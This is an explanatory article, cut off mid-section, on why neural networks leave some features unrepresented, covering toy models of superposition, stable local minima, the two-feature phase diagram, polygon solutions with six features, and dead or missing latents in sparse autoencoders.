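# Features That Neural Networks Never Learn to Represent: Stable Local Optima, Dead Latents and Missing Concepts

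## What it means for a network to leave a feature out

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers to produce an output. The numbers inside a layer are called its activations. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside trained networks, usually describe activations in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". A layer has limited room for features, and training sometimes ends with some or most of them missing from the activations. The output for a missing feature is constant, whether or not the input has that property.

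Related problems affect sparse autoencoders, which are networks that researchers train on the activations of another network. Some of a sparse autoencoder's units never activate, and some concepts that the original network represents have no unit. These failures are easy to confuse, so it helps to start with a model small enough that "left out" has an exact meaning.

### Features as directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered several definitions of a feature and were not fully happy with any of them. Defining a feature as any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures like "cat plus car". Defining it as any property that people understand would exclude those nobody has noticed yet, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding network might detect. They leaned towards defining it as a property to which a large enough network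 would reliably dedicate a neuron (a single unit of a layer), though they admit this is slightly circular. In their mathematics, which does not depend on the choice of definition, a feature is a number that is zero when the property is absent and positive when it is present.

Now take a hidden layer, one that sits between input and output, with m units. Its activations form a list h of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space, and m is the hidden dimension. Elhage and colleagues assume that each feature i has its own direction in this space, the representation vector Wᵢ, and that the features simply add up:

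h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i. The larger xᵢ is, the further h moves along the feature's vector Wᵢ, and an absent feature does not move h at all. The length of Wᵢ therefore shows whether the layer encodes the feature. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, count a feature as well represented when this length is close to 1 and as lost when it is zero. If the length is zero, xᵢ has no effect on h. In practice the length is often tiny rather than exactly zero, and Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, treat those features as unrepresented too.

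If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, every feature can have a direction at right angles to all the others, and none has to be left out. If there are more features than dimensions, the layer can still represent the extra ones by letting their vectors overlap, which is called superposition. This overlap causes interference, so reading off one feature also picks up a bit of the others.

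*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours as an illustration. It represents red, green and blue as three arrows of length 1 in two dimensions, each at 120 degrees to the others. The reading for red at any point is the point's dot product with the red arrow (multiply the two lists of coordinates entry by entry and add up the results). Pure red then reads as 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue. The two −1/2s are interference, but they are harmless because a colour cannot contain a negative amount of green or blue, so every negative reading can be replaced with zero.

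Superposition causes errors when colors are mixed. Red and green together at full strength are each read as only 1/2. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3) are represented by the same point, so no method of reading that point could tell them apart. Superposition therefore suits sparse features, meaning that only a few are active on any one input.

### The toy model and the two jobs of its bias

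Elhage and colleagues built the smallest network in which all of this happens. Its input is a list x of n made-up features. Each feature is zero most of the time and otherwise takes a random value spread evenly between 0 and 1 (a choice that Elhage and colleagues call arbitrary). The network squeezes the list into m dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is the matrix whose columns are the representation vectors, so the first line is the earlier sum in shorter form. The second line takes the dot product of h with each feature's vector, adds a constant bᵢ called the bias, and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The network uses the same W to write features into h and to read them back out.

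Training looks for the W and b that make the average of this loss as small as possible:

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The weight Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which represents how much that feature helps with a given task. Detecting floppy ears, for instance, is very useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart.

When a feature's vector is zero, the dot product is always zero, so the output is a constant set by the bias. Elhage and colleagues show this in a run without superposition, with 20 features in 5 dimensions. The five most important features each got their own dimension and a bias of zero. The other fifteen got zero vectors, and their biases settled at each feature's average value.

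For features in superposition, the useful bias is negative. Suppose two vectors of length 1 have a dot product of 0.1. Whenever the first feature is fully on, the second one reads as 0.1 even if it is absent. A bias of −0.1 pushes that phantom reading down to zero, but it also cuts a true reading of 1 down to 0.9. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, a rescaling can make up for this: if every vector grows by about 5% and the bias by about 11%, the true reading returns to 1 and the phantom stays at zero. (This is exact only for features that are either 0 or 1. Weaker values still come out too low.)

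### The best constant and what it costs

Why does the bias of an omitted feature settle at the average? Say the output for feature x is a constant c. The expected squared error, with E standing for the average over inputs, is

E[(x − c)²] = E[x²] − 2c·E[x] + c²

This is a parabola in c with slope 2c − 2E[x], which is zero at c = E[x], so the best constant is the mean. Substituting c = E[x] gives E[x²] − E[x]², which is the variance. Importance multiplies the whole expression, so it does not change the best constant. ReLU can still output that constant, because the mean of a non-negative feature is non-negative.

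A feature that is active with probability p, and uniform on [0, 1] when active, has a mean of p/2 and a mean square of p/3. If the network always outputs zero for this feature, the loss is p/3. Always outputting the mean reduces the loss by p²/4, to p/3 − p²/4, which is a fractional reduction of 3p/4. Guo and colleagues derive the general case, where the best bias is p times the feature's average strength when active.

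| Probability of being active | Best constant | Loss if the output is always 0 | Loss with the best constant | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3333 | 0.0833 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1667 | 0.1042 | 37.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.00333 | 0.00331 | 0.75% |

For a feature that is active on one input in a hundred, then, outputting the average is barely better than outputting zero. The output is always 0.005, while the true value averages 0.5 when the feature is active. The bottom row also shows why dropping a rare feature adds little to the loss. Leaving this one out adds about a twenty-fifth as much as leaving out an equally important feature that is always active.

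The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures recovery with R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared error to the variance. Perfect recovery gives an R² of 1, and the baseline, a constant guess equal to the mean, gives 0.

### How training can settle at zero

Training usually starts from random weights and then runs gradient descent, which finds the direction in which a small change to all the weights would lower the loss fastest, takes a small step that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The process is like walking in thick fog and always stepping downhill. The walker stops making progress at a critical point, where the ground is level. A critical point might be a saddle, where the ground still falls away in some direction and a small nudge gets the walker moving again. It might also be a local minimum, where every small step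 leads up. There can be a much deeper valley elsewhere, but the walker cannot detect it from the slope underfoot.

In the toy model, leaving a feature out is a critical point of the loss, at least if the features are independent and the biases have already settled. This is because the same matrix W encodes and decodes the features. If the omitted feature has a short vector of length ε, the model reconstructs its value scaled by ε², and the interference it causes also adds to the loss in proportion to ε². Both effects shrink faster than ε as the vector approaches zero, so the gradient with respect to the feature's vector is zero there. If the gain from representing the feature is larger than the interference in at least one direction, zero is a saddle point and the feature can grow from a tiny random start. If the interference is larger in every direction, zero is a local minimum and the feature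 stays out. The outcome depends on how sparse and how important the features are, and on the vectors already in place.

If a network has too few dimensions, a local minimum that leaves out some features may be the best that any setting of the weights can achieve, and then more training will not help. In other cases, a better arrangement exists but the run failed to reach it. A single trained network is not enough to tell which has happened. When Elhage and colleagues mapped the behaviour of their smallest models, they trained ten networks for every setting and discarded the one with the highest loss, a sensible precaution if some runs end in worse minima than others.

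### Reading a network with a sparse autoencoder

In the toy model, a researcher can check the length of each feature's vector directly, because the researcher defined the features. The features of a language model are not known in advance, so researchers have to infer from its activations which features might have produced them.

The usual tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, also known as a dictionary. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) approximate each activation vector as a constant plus a sum of directions, weighted by how active each one is. This reverses the toy model, which builds activations from features. Because they expected superposition, they allowed for more directions than the layer had neurons. For a layer of 512 neurons, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 directions.

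Write a for the vector of activations. In its basic form the dictionary computes

z = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_pre) + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_pre

The first line is the encoder. Each entry of z is a latent, a unit that should be zero on most inputs and stand for a single concept. The second line is the decoder, which multiplies each latent by its own direction and adds everything up to give â, an estimate of the original activations. With every latent at zero, the dictionary returns the constant b_pre, much as the toy model returns its bias for a feature that it does not encode. (Anthropic, the AI company behind both the toy model and this dictionary, calls the latents "features" in its papers. That invites confusion, since a latent is part of the dictionary and a feature is a property of the input.)

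Good reconstruction alone would not make the latents readable, so training also has to keep most of them at zero. One way is to add the sum of all latent activations, times a constant, to the loss as a penalty, so that every active latent raises the loss. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) instead uses TopK, which keeps only the k largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The paper points out that the penalty pulls every activation towards zero, including those that should be large, while TopK avoids this and lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) lists two further variants as state of the art: BatchTopK, which applies the limit across a whole batch of inputs, and JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each latent.

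These dictionaries can be very large. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained three of them on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from Anthropic. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token (a word or a piece of a word).

### An unencoded feature, a missing concept and a dead latent

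Suppose someone searches a dictionary for a latent that responds to the Sicilian Defence, a chess opening, and finds none. What follows from that?

The network may never have encoded the opening in the layer that the dictionary reads. This corresponds to the zero vector in the toy model, and no dictionary for that layer, however large, could find the feature. By the standard of Shi and colleagues, a layer represents a feature if some decoder, meaning any way of reading the activations, predicts the feature better than a guess that ignores the activations. Absence is therefore hard to prove, because one would have to rule out every decoder. People usually try a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to predict the feature, but a low score is only weak evidence of absence. Shi and colleagues work through a case of two overlapping features in which every linear decoder misses half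 of each feature's variance, while a decoder with a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly as long as the features are rare.

Alternatively, the network may encode the opening while the dictionary has no latent for it. In that case, a probe would succeed on the activations, or the network would answer questions about the opening correctly, but no latent would track the topic. The dictionary might be too small, or it might use several latents for slightly different versions of one concept, which Shi and colleagues list among the known failures of the method. Templeton and colleagues say that their set of latents is incomplete. This case is more worrying for anyone who relies on a dictionary to check a model, because the network can act on a concept that the dictionary doesn't show.

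A dead latent is a unit of the dictionary that has not activated over a long stretch of data, which both Templeton and colleagues and Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens. It is unused capacity with no concept attached, so finding one does not by itself prove that any concept is missing. Nor does a higher share of dead latents mean that a dictionary has fewer live ones. Of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the smallest had 1 million latents, about 2% of them dead. About 65% were dead in the largest, but it still had nearly 12 million live latents, more than eleven times as many as the smallest.

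The share of dead latents also depends heavily on factors that have little to do with concepts. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with identical settings on different networks. Almost no latents died on GPT-2, an early language model, while 72% died on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. They trace most of the gap to a large constant offset in AlphaFold3's activations. Subtracting the average activation beforehand cut the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 98% to under 5%, without changing what AlphaFold3 encoded.

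Still, dead latents can cause a dictionary to miss concepts. If 70% of a dictionary's 32,000 latents are dead, at most 9,600 remain to represent concepts. On ESM3, another protein model, Simon and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on centred activations recovered more biological concepts than one four times its size trained on uncentred activations. A large number of dead latents is therefore a good reason to look for missing concepts, although it does not indicate which ones are missing.

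## Two features in one dimension

The smallest toy model that cannot represent all its features perfectly has two features and one hidden dimension. Each representation vector is a single number, so W is a pair of weights (w₁, w₂), and the hidden layer holds one value, h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The model is simple enough that we can work out by hand whether a weight of zero will stay at zero.

Suppose feature 1 has importance 1 and feature 2 has importance 0.1. Each is independently active with probability p, and its value is uniform on [0, 1] when active.

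### Omission or an opposed pair

One option is W = (1, 0), which gives the whole dimension to feature 1. With a bias of zero, the output for feature 1 is always exactly right. The output for feature 2 is always its mean, p/2, so the loss is the variance of feature 2 times its importance:

L(omission) = 0.1(p/3 − p²/4)

The other option is W = (1, −1) with both biases at zero, so that the features point in opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement antipodal. The hidden value is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right, because ReLU sets the absent feature's negative value to zero. Errors appear only when both features are active. If their values are 0.8 and 0.3, for example, the hidden value is 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0. Each output is too low by 0.3, the smaller of the two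 feature values.

The same holds for any two values. The smaller of two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 has a mean square of 1/6, and both features are active with probability p², so

L(pair) = (1 + 0.1)p²/6 = 1.1p²/6

For small p, the loss from omission shrinks roughly in proportion to p, while the loss from the pair shrinks with p². The two are equal at p = 0.16, and the pair is better below that. (Fine-tuning the pair's weights and biases would lower its loss a bit more, so the true crossover is a little higher.)

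### A small step away from zero

At p = 0.13, the loss is 0.00391 for omission and 0.00310 for the pair, about a fifth lower. Would gradient descent get from omission to the pair?

If feature 2 is given a small weight −e, then h = x₁ − e·x₂ and the output for feature 1 becomes ReLU(x₁ − e·x₂). This output is wrong only when both features are active, and the error is then usually e·x₂. Since x₂ has a mean square of 1/3 when active, this raises the loss by about (p²/3)e².

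The output for feature 2 becomes b₂ − e·x₁ + e²x₂. ReLU has no effect here, because the bias is near p/2 and keeps the output positive. The term e²x₂ recovers a little of feature 2, and −e·x₁ is interference from feature 1. Once the bias has readjusted, the expected squared error is the variance of (1 − e²)x₂ + e·x₁. Both features have the same variance, V = p/3 − p²/4, so this comes to

V(1 − e²)² + Ve² = V(1 − e² + e⁴)

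Partially recovering feature 2 reduces the error by about 2Ve², and interference adds back Ve². With an importance of 0.1, the loss on feature 2 falls by about 0.1(p/3 − p²/4)e².

At p = 0.13, the loss on feature 2 falls by 0.0039e² and the loss on feature 1 rises by 0.0056e², so the total rises by 0.0017e². Adjusting feature 1's weight and bias, mostly by making the weight slightly larger, reduces this rise to about 0.0013e². A small positive weight is much worse, because feature 1 then seems to be present whenever feature 2 is active alone. Omission is therefore a local minimum at p = 0.13, although the pair has a lower loss.

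At p = 0.05 the same step lowers the total loss, because the loss on feature 2 falls by 0.0016e² and the loss on feature 1 rises by only 0.0008e². Zero is therefore a saddle point.

| Probability of being active | Loss with omission | Loss with the pair | Change in loss after a small step, other parameters readjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.00567 | 0.00733 | +0.0061e² |
| 0.13 | 0.00391 | 0.00310 | +0.0013e² |
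| 0.05 | 0.00160 | 0.00046 | −0.0008e² |

The step raises the loss only when p is above about 0.098, so omission is stable in that range. The pair would still be better until p reaches roughly 0.16, above which omission is better.

The bias causes the trap at p = 0.13. In the opposed pair, the biases are zero, so ReLU removes negative interference. Near omission, the bias for feature 2 is positive, which lowers the loss by predicting the feature's average but also lets the interference through. If ReLU blocked this interference, the step would lower the loss on feature 2 by 0.0078e² instead of 0.0039e², which would be more than enough to outweigh the added loss on feature 1.

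The trap is shallow, though. If feature 1's weight and bias stay fixed, the loss peaks at about 0.00392 when feature 2's weight is near −0.09, and by −0.14 it is lower than at the start. The barrier's height is only about a quarter of a percent of the loss. If a training run starts from a weight of −0.05 and follows the slope closely, the weight will return to zero, but a run that takes large or noisy steps might clear the barrier.

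### The phase diagram

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues trained this two-feature model with the importance of the first feature fixed at 1. They varied the importance of the second from 0.1 to 10, and how often the features were active from always to one input in a hundred. For each combination, they recorded whether the trained networks left out the second feature, stored it in superposition, or used the whole dimension for it. They called the result a phase diagram, after the charts that show when a substance is solid, liquid or gas.

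They also drew a theoretical version of the diagram by calculating the losses of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1) and marking which was lowest at each point. The two diagrams broadly agreed. The dimension represents only the more important feature when features are often active, and both features in opposite directions when they are rare enough.

In the theoretical diagram the boundaries are sharp. At the crossover worked out above, the best weight for feature 2 jumps from 0 to −1 without passing through the values in between. Elhage and colleagues describe this as a first-order phase change, because the loss curves of two separate solutions cross and the slope of the lowest loss changes abruptly. They found similar boundaries with three features in two dimensions. (With more features, the arrangements include polygons.)

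The theoretical diagram shows which solution has the lowest loss, but training may reach a different one. With an importance of 0.1 and p = 0.13, the diagram shows superposition, yet a run that starts with feature 2's weight close enough to zero can end in omission. The diagram of trained networks doesn't show which solution an individual run reaches either, because each point is an average over several runs, excluding the worst.

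The boundaries also depend on the choice of model. In a comment published with the paper, Kshitij Sachan reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had reproduced the diagrams but found that they looked quite different with other activation functions (functions, such as ReLU, that transform a unit's output).

Such a diagram can also be misread if training stops too early, because unfinished learning can look like a genuine compromise. In a more recent replication, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so every feature could have its own dimension and superposition was unnecessary. When each feature was active on 1% of inputs, about 82% of features appeared to be in superposition after 1,500 training steps, but none did after 8,000. The network learns rare features slowly because they appear in few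 training batches.

In a different setup from the same paper, the model really did omit features. Bal trained an 8-dimensional model on 32 features of gradually decreasing importance, each active 5% of the time. It represented the 22 most important features well and shrank the vectors of the other 10 to nearly zero, although nothing in the setup specified a cutoff.

### Exact loss surfaces without biases

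In another comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper, Tom McGrath, a research scientist at DeepMind, found an exact formula for the expected loss of the two-feature model without biases. The formula gives the loss at any pair of weights, not just at a few hand-picked solutions. Plotting it produces a surface whose low points are the solutions that training can settle into.

McGrath found a solution missing from the phase diagram, in which both weights are about 1/√2, or 0.71. Each output is then half the sum of the two features, so the two features cannot be told apart from the output. He called this the "confused feature" regime, which occurs when both features are important and often active. Elhage et al. replied that they had not realised this could happen without correlated features.

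For some combinations of importance and sparsity, the surface has two distinct minima, even when solutions that differ only by flipping both signs are counted as the same. Each minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which gradient descent leads to it. McGrath reported that the best solution can have a considerably smaller basin than a worse one, for instance near a phase boundary. Most random starts could then lead to the worse solution, and choosing the most common result across runs would select it.

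In *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, a conference talk on the toy model, Gerraty (2023) worked through the case where both features are equally important. The confused solution and the opposed pair are both local minima at every level of sparsity, unless the features are never active. The confused solution is better when the features are active more than about 58% of the time, and the opposed pair is better below that.

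If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, Gerraty's formulas give a loss of about 0.0160 for the confused solution and 0.0008 for the pair, a nearly twentyfold difference. The confused solution is still a local minimum, though the loss surface around it is almost flat in the direction of escape.

The omission trap calculated earlier does not appear on these surfaces, and the point (1, 0) is not among Gerraty's critical points. Without a bias, the output for an omitted feature is zero, which is below the feature's average. A small positive weight e adds e·x₁ to that output, which lowers the loss by about p²e/2. For small enough e, this reduction is larger than any increase proportional to e², so the weight moves away from zero. With a bias already set at the average, the reduction disappears, because the value of feature 1 provides no information about feature 2.

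### Learning rate and starting bias

If several minima exist, the training procedure helps determine which one a run reaches. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) studied this in a larger toy model in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*. They compressed 512 features, each active on one input in 64, into 64 numbers with a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons to recover the original features.

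A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. Networks trained at higher learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step, had many more monosemantic neurons but reached the same loss as networks trained at lower rates. At the highest rate in one set of runs, 503 of the 512 features had one monosemantic neuron each and 5 had two. The remaining 4 had neurons that responded mostly to them.

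Jermyn and colleagues weakly favoured the view that these were separate minima rather than different points along one flat valley. They argued that if such a valley connected the solutions, the number of monosemantic neurons should have kept drifting after the loss levelled off, and they saw little drift.

The monosemantic neurons tended to have moderately negative biases, so Jermyn and colleagues started the biases at around −1, well below the typical input to a neuron. At first no neuron activated, so the gradient was zero and training could not begin. They therefore shrank the biases slowly towards zero until neurons began to activate, and turned off the shrinking for the second half of training. Even at very low learning rates, the networks became highly monosemantic, with a similar loss. The exact starting bias made little difference if it was below about −0.125, or minus the square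 root of the feature frequency.

The method was less reliable on a harder task, in which the network had to compute the absolute values of the features. On this task, the more monosemantic solutions also had lower losses, so ending up in the wrong minimum did hurt performance. Reaching the more monosemantic solutions required a negative starting bias and either a high learning rate or biases that shrank more slowly. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that when the biases shrank quickly, they left the useful range before the network had learned enough of the task.

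Most of these experiments concern how a network arranges its features, but one result bears on whether it leaves any out. When some features were much rarer than others, the number of monosemantic neurons kept rising after the loss had visibly stopped falling. Jermyn and colleagues suspected that the networks were still learning the rarest features, which contribute very little to the loss. A flat loss curve is therefore poor evidence that a network has finished learning its features.

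Small changes in the starting weights can also decide which algorithm is learned by a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) trained small two-layer transformers to sort, with 100 random starts per setting. When both layers began with weights of scale 0.01, 26% of the networks learned a two-stage algorithm. Raising only the second layer's scale to 0.013 increased this to 100%, and raising only the first layer's to 0.012 reduced it to zero. The paper's tentative explanation is that larger starting weights produce larger gradients early on, so the layer that has them develops its structure first.

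## Six features in two dimensions

In the two-feature model, the output for an omitted feature settles at the feature's average. A network can also omit a feature by always outputting zero for it, which is much harder for training to undo. Both forms of omission occur in a slightly larger toy model with two hidden dimensions, analysed in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023).

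The network is still ReLU(WᵀWx + b), now with c features of equal importance. Every input has exactly one active feature, picked at random, and its strength is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. This is the limit of extreme sparsity. The only possible errors are a wrong output for the active feature and outputs above zero for absent features. The inputs are simple enough that Chen and colleagues could derive an exact formula for the loss for any weights and biases.

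### Polygons

Chen and colleagues proved that many critical points of this loss are regular polygons. At these points, k of the c features have representation vectors of equal length, which point from the origin to the corners of a regular k-sided polygon. The other c − k features have vectors of length zero. For six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points but do not claim to have found them all.

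The square is the easiest to check. Its four arrows have length 1, and its corners have zero bias. Neighbouring arrows are at right angles, so they do not interfere. Opposite arrows form the same opposed pair as in one dimension. The square therefore reconstructs four features perfectly, and all of its loss comes from the features it leaves out.

A fifth arrow narrows the angle between neighbours to 72 degrees, so they overlap. In the five-sided solution, each arrow has length 1.170 and each corner has a bias of −0.282. When one feature is fully on, its own output is 1.09 and each neighbour's is 0.14. A feature with strength below about 0.21 produces no output, because the bias cancels it.

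The six-sided solution has longer arrows (1.321), a more negative bias (−0.618) and larger errors. When one feature is fully on, its output is 1.13 and each neighbour's output is 0.25. A feature with a strength below about 0.35 gives no output.

### Silent features and averaged features

If a feature's vector is zero, its output is ReLU(b) on every input. When b is negative, that output is zero, and we can call the feature silent.

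Gradient descent gets no signal about a silent feature. A small change to the bias leaves it negative, so the output stays at zero. Giving the feature a short vector also leaves its output at zero, because the vector's overlaps with the other vectors are too small to outweigh the bias. In the five-sided solution, the negative biases at the corners also cancel any small readings that the new vector causes there. The loss is then exactly flat in the feature's three parameters, which are its bias and the two coordinates of its vector. With six features, the silent one can have a vector of any length up to about 0.24 without changing the loss, if its bias is below −0.282. The hidden layer then carries a faint trace of the feature, but this trace does not affect the output.

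When b is positive, the output is b on every input, and the best value is again the feature's average, which here is 1/(2c), or 1/12 for six features. The gradient of the loss is zero only at this positive value, whereas a silent feature can have any negative bias. We can call a feature with this positive bias averaged.

A silent feature adds its mean square, 1/(3c), to the loss, where c is the number of features. If the network outputs the feature's mean instead of zero, the loss falls by the squared mean, 1/(4c²), which is 1/144 or 0.00694 for six features. The two five-sided solutions that Chen and colleagues list have losses of 0.06874 and 0.06180, which differ by this amount.

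| Corners | Vector length | Bias at the corners | Omitted features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | two silent | 0.11111 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | two averaged | 0.09722 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | one silent | 0.06874 |
| 5 | 1.170 | −0.282 | one averaged | 0.06180 |
| 6 | 1.321 | −0.618 | none | 0.04819 |

In the five-sided solution with a silent feature, omitting that feature adds 0.0556 to the loss, while errors on the other five features add only 0.0132. Adding the sixth feature more than triples those errors, to 0.0482, but the total loss still falls.

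With more features, the best polygon may leave some out. For seven features, Chen and colleagues' formulas give a loss of 0.0833 for the seven-sided solution and a nearly equal 0.0838 for six sides with one averaged feature. For eight features, the loss is 0.1155 for the eight-sided solution but 0.1106 for seven sides with one averaged feature, so a network does better by omitting one feature than by fitting all eight into a regular polygon.

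Chen and colleagues checked every number of features from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four, and found no regular polygon of this kind that includes all the features.

This limit comes from the varying strengths of the features. If every feature were either 0 or 1, any number of them would fit in two dimensions, as long as only one was active at a time. For example, a network could represent six features with arrows of length √2 and biases of −1. The output would be 2 − 1 = 1 for the active feature and 1 − 1 = 0 for each neighbour, so the loss would be zero. But the same network would output zero for a feature with a strength of 0.4, since 2 × 0.4 − 1 is negative.

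### A stability test for the averaged feature

For six features, the five-sided solution is worse than the six-sided one, but small steps may not lead from the first to the second. A silent sixth feature has no gradient to follow. If the sixth feature is averaged instead, we can calculate whether small steps improve the solution, much as in the two-feature case.

Suppose the omitted feature gets a short vector u of length ε, while its bias b stays at 1/(2c) and the other columns of W stay fixed. When a corner feature with vector Wⱼ is active at strength μ, the output for the omitted feature should be zero but is b + μ(u·Wⱼ). Averaged over μ, its squared error is

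b² + b(u·Wⱼ) + (u·Wⱼ)²/3

The middle terms cancel when summed over the corners because the corner vectors of a regular polygon add up to zero. If each corner vector has length l, the squared overlaps add up to kl²ε²/2 for any direction of u. Interference therefore adds kl²ε²/6.

When the omitted feature is itself active at strength μ, its output is b + ε²μ, which is usually closer to μ than before. The average squared error falls by (2/3 − b)ε², ignoring higher powers of ε. Each feature is active on one input in c, so the total change in loss is

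(1/c)(kl²/6 − 2/3 + 1/(2c))ε²

For the five-sided solution with six features, the terms in the second bracket sum to 1.142 − 0.667 + 0.083 = 0.558. Dividing by 6 gives a rise in loss of 0.093ε². Interference raises the loss by almost twice as much as partly recovering the feature lowers it, so a small vector shrinks back to zero.

This test holds the other vectors still, so a coordinated movement of all the vectors could in principle still lower the loss. Chen and colleagues ruled this out by computing the curvature of the loss at this solution with all 18 parameters free to move. The curvature was positive in every direction except rotation of the whole polygon, which leaves the loss unchanged. The five-sided solution with an averaged sixth feature is therefore a local minimum, although its loss is 28% higher than the six-sided solution's.

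### The training runs

Chen and colleagues traced the path of training by starting runs near a four-sided solution, with a little random noise added, so that the runs would pass through solutions with high loss. Each run used 1,000 training examples in batches of 20 and lasted 4,500 epochs. The loss curves had long plateaus, some of which ended in sudden drops, and every plateau they examined matched a solution in the catalogue.

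Of 30 runs from random starts, only seven moved from one plateau to another, and none of those seven ended up representing all six features. Three ended with five corners and two with a complete square. The last two ended as squares with some silent corners, so one network represented three features and the other only two.

A second experiment used 400 runs that started from weights drawn at random from a Bayesian posterior, which is a probability distribution over weights given some data. The data here consisted of only 100 examples. Plateaus at the catalogued losses dominated these runs too.

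Chen and colleagues list the transitions they saw across both experiments. Whenever a network gained a feature, that feature had previously been averaged. The list has no case of a silent feature gaining a working vector. In the only listed change to a silent feature, a five-sided network moved to the version with an averaged sixth feature, which lowered its loss by 0.00694 but did not make it represent anything new.

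### Why some plateaus end and others last

An averaged feature has a positive output on every input, so ReLU lets its gradient through. This matters most when the polygon has a gap. Suppose three corners of a square are working and the vector at the fourth has shrunk to zero. The remaining vectors no longer sum to zero, so the middle terms in the stability test no longer cancel. With six features, a short vector of length ε pointing into the gap then lowers the loss by about ε/72. For small ε this outweighs any increase in the loss proportional to ε², so the averaged feature grows into the empty corner, while the silent feature that used to be there stays silent.

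This could explain how a network fills an incomplete square, at least if the vector at the silent corner is short. It does not explain how a complete square becomes a pentagon, because the four vectors of a complete square add up to zero and there is no such pull. For an averaged feature next to a complete square, with six features in total, the stability test gives a small positive value, 0.014ε². This value leaves out the interference at the four corners, where no negative bias absorbs it. By this test the feature should stay unrepresented, yet three of the seven runs went from a complete square to a pentagon.

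The most likely explanation is that the barrier is low and the runs were noisy. In a sample of 1,000 examples, some features appear more often than others, so their pulls on the averaged feature do not cancel exactly, and batches of 20 add further noise. The other vectors can also move out of the way while the new one grows. Crossing the barrier lowers the loss by about a third, from 0.104 to 0.069.

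Going from five corners to six requires a larger rearrangement and lowers the loss less. All five vectors have to lengthen, the angles between neighbors have to shrink from 72 to 60 degrees, and the biases have to more than double in magnitude. Chen and colleagues never saw this happen in training, and they suggest that it may be possible but very unlikely at any one step.

A later rerun by Neubauer and Assis supports the idea that the training procedure matters. They trained networks with six features and two dimensions on inputs where each feature was either 0 or 1. With very sparse inputs, the best solution had six sides, but runs that started from a noisy square seldom reached it. In a few runs with a step size ten times larger, Neubauer found six-sided solutions more often.

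Features that started with a small vector and a large negative bias usually stayed silent until the end. Neubauer and Assis call these "dead neurons" and think they are the main reason runs that started from a noisy square had a higher average loss than runs that started from six sides.

### What the learning coefficient measures

Chen and colleagues also asked which solution would be most probable under a Bayesian method. Such a method gives every setting of the weights a probability, based on how well that setting fits the data and how plausible it was beforehand, instead of following a slope from one starting point. A solution's share of the probability depends on its loss and on how many nearby settings fit almost as well.

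The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the volume of settings around a solution shrinks as their loss is required to be closer to the solution's. When their loss must be within a small tolerance t of the solution's, the volume is roughly proportional to t^λ, and *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines λ as this exponent. A low λ means that many settings do about as well as the solution, so the data need to determine the solution less precisely. In this sense, λ measures complexity.

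For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of parameters, because the bowl's width in each direction shrinks with the square root of t. Flat directions do not count. The model with six features has 18 parameters, made up of 12 vector coordinates and 6 biases. Rotating the six-sided solution does not change the loss, so 17 directions count and λ is 8.5. In the five-sided solution, the silent feature's three parameters are also free, so 14 directions count and λ is 7. If the model instead outputs the sixth feature's average, those three parameters are fixed again and λ returns to 8.5.

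Halving the tolerance shrinks the volume of the region around the five-sided solution 128-fold if the sixth feature is silent, and about 360-fold if it is averaged.

### The shift from five features to six

With n training examples, the probability around a solution is roughly e^(−F), where

F = nL + λ ln n + constant

The solution with the lowest F has the largest share. The loss matters more as n grows, because nL increases faster than λ ln n. The constant reflects the prior, which here favours weights and biases close to zero. The constant is 3.62 for the five-sided solution with a silent feature and 6.38 for the six-sided one.

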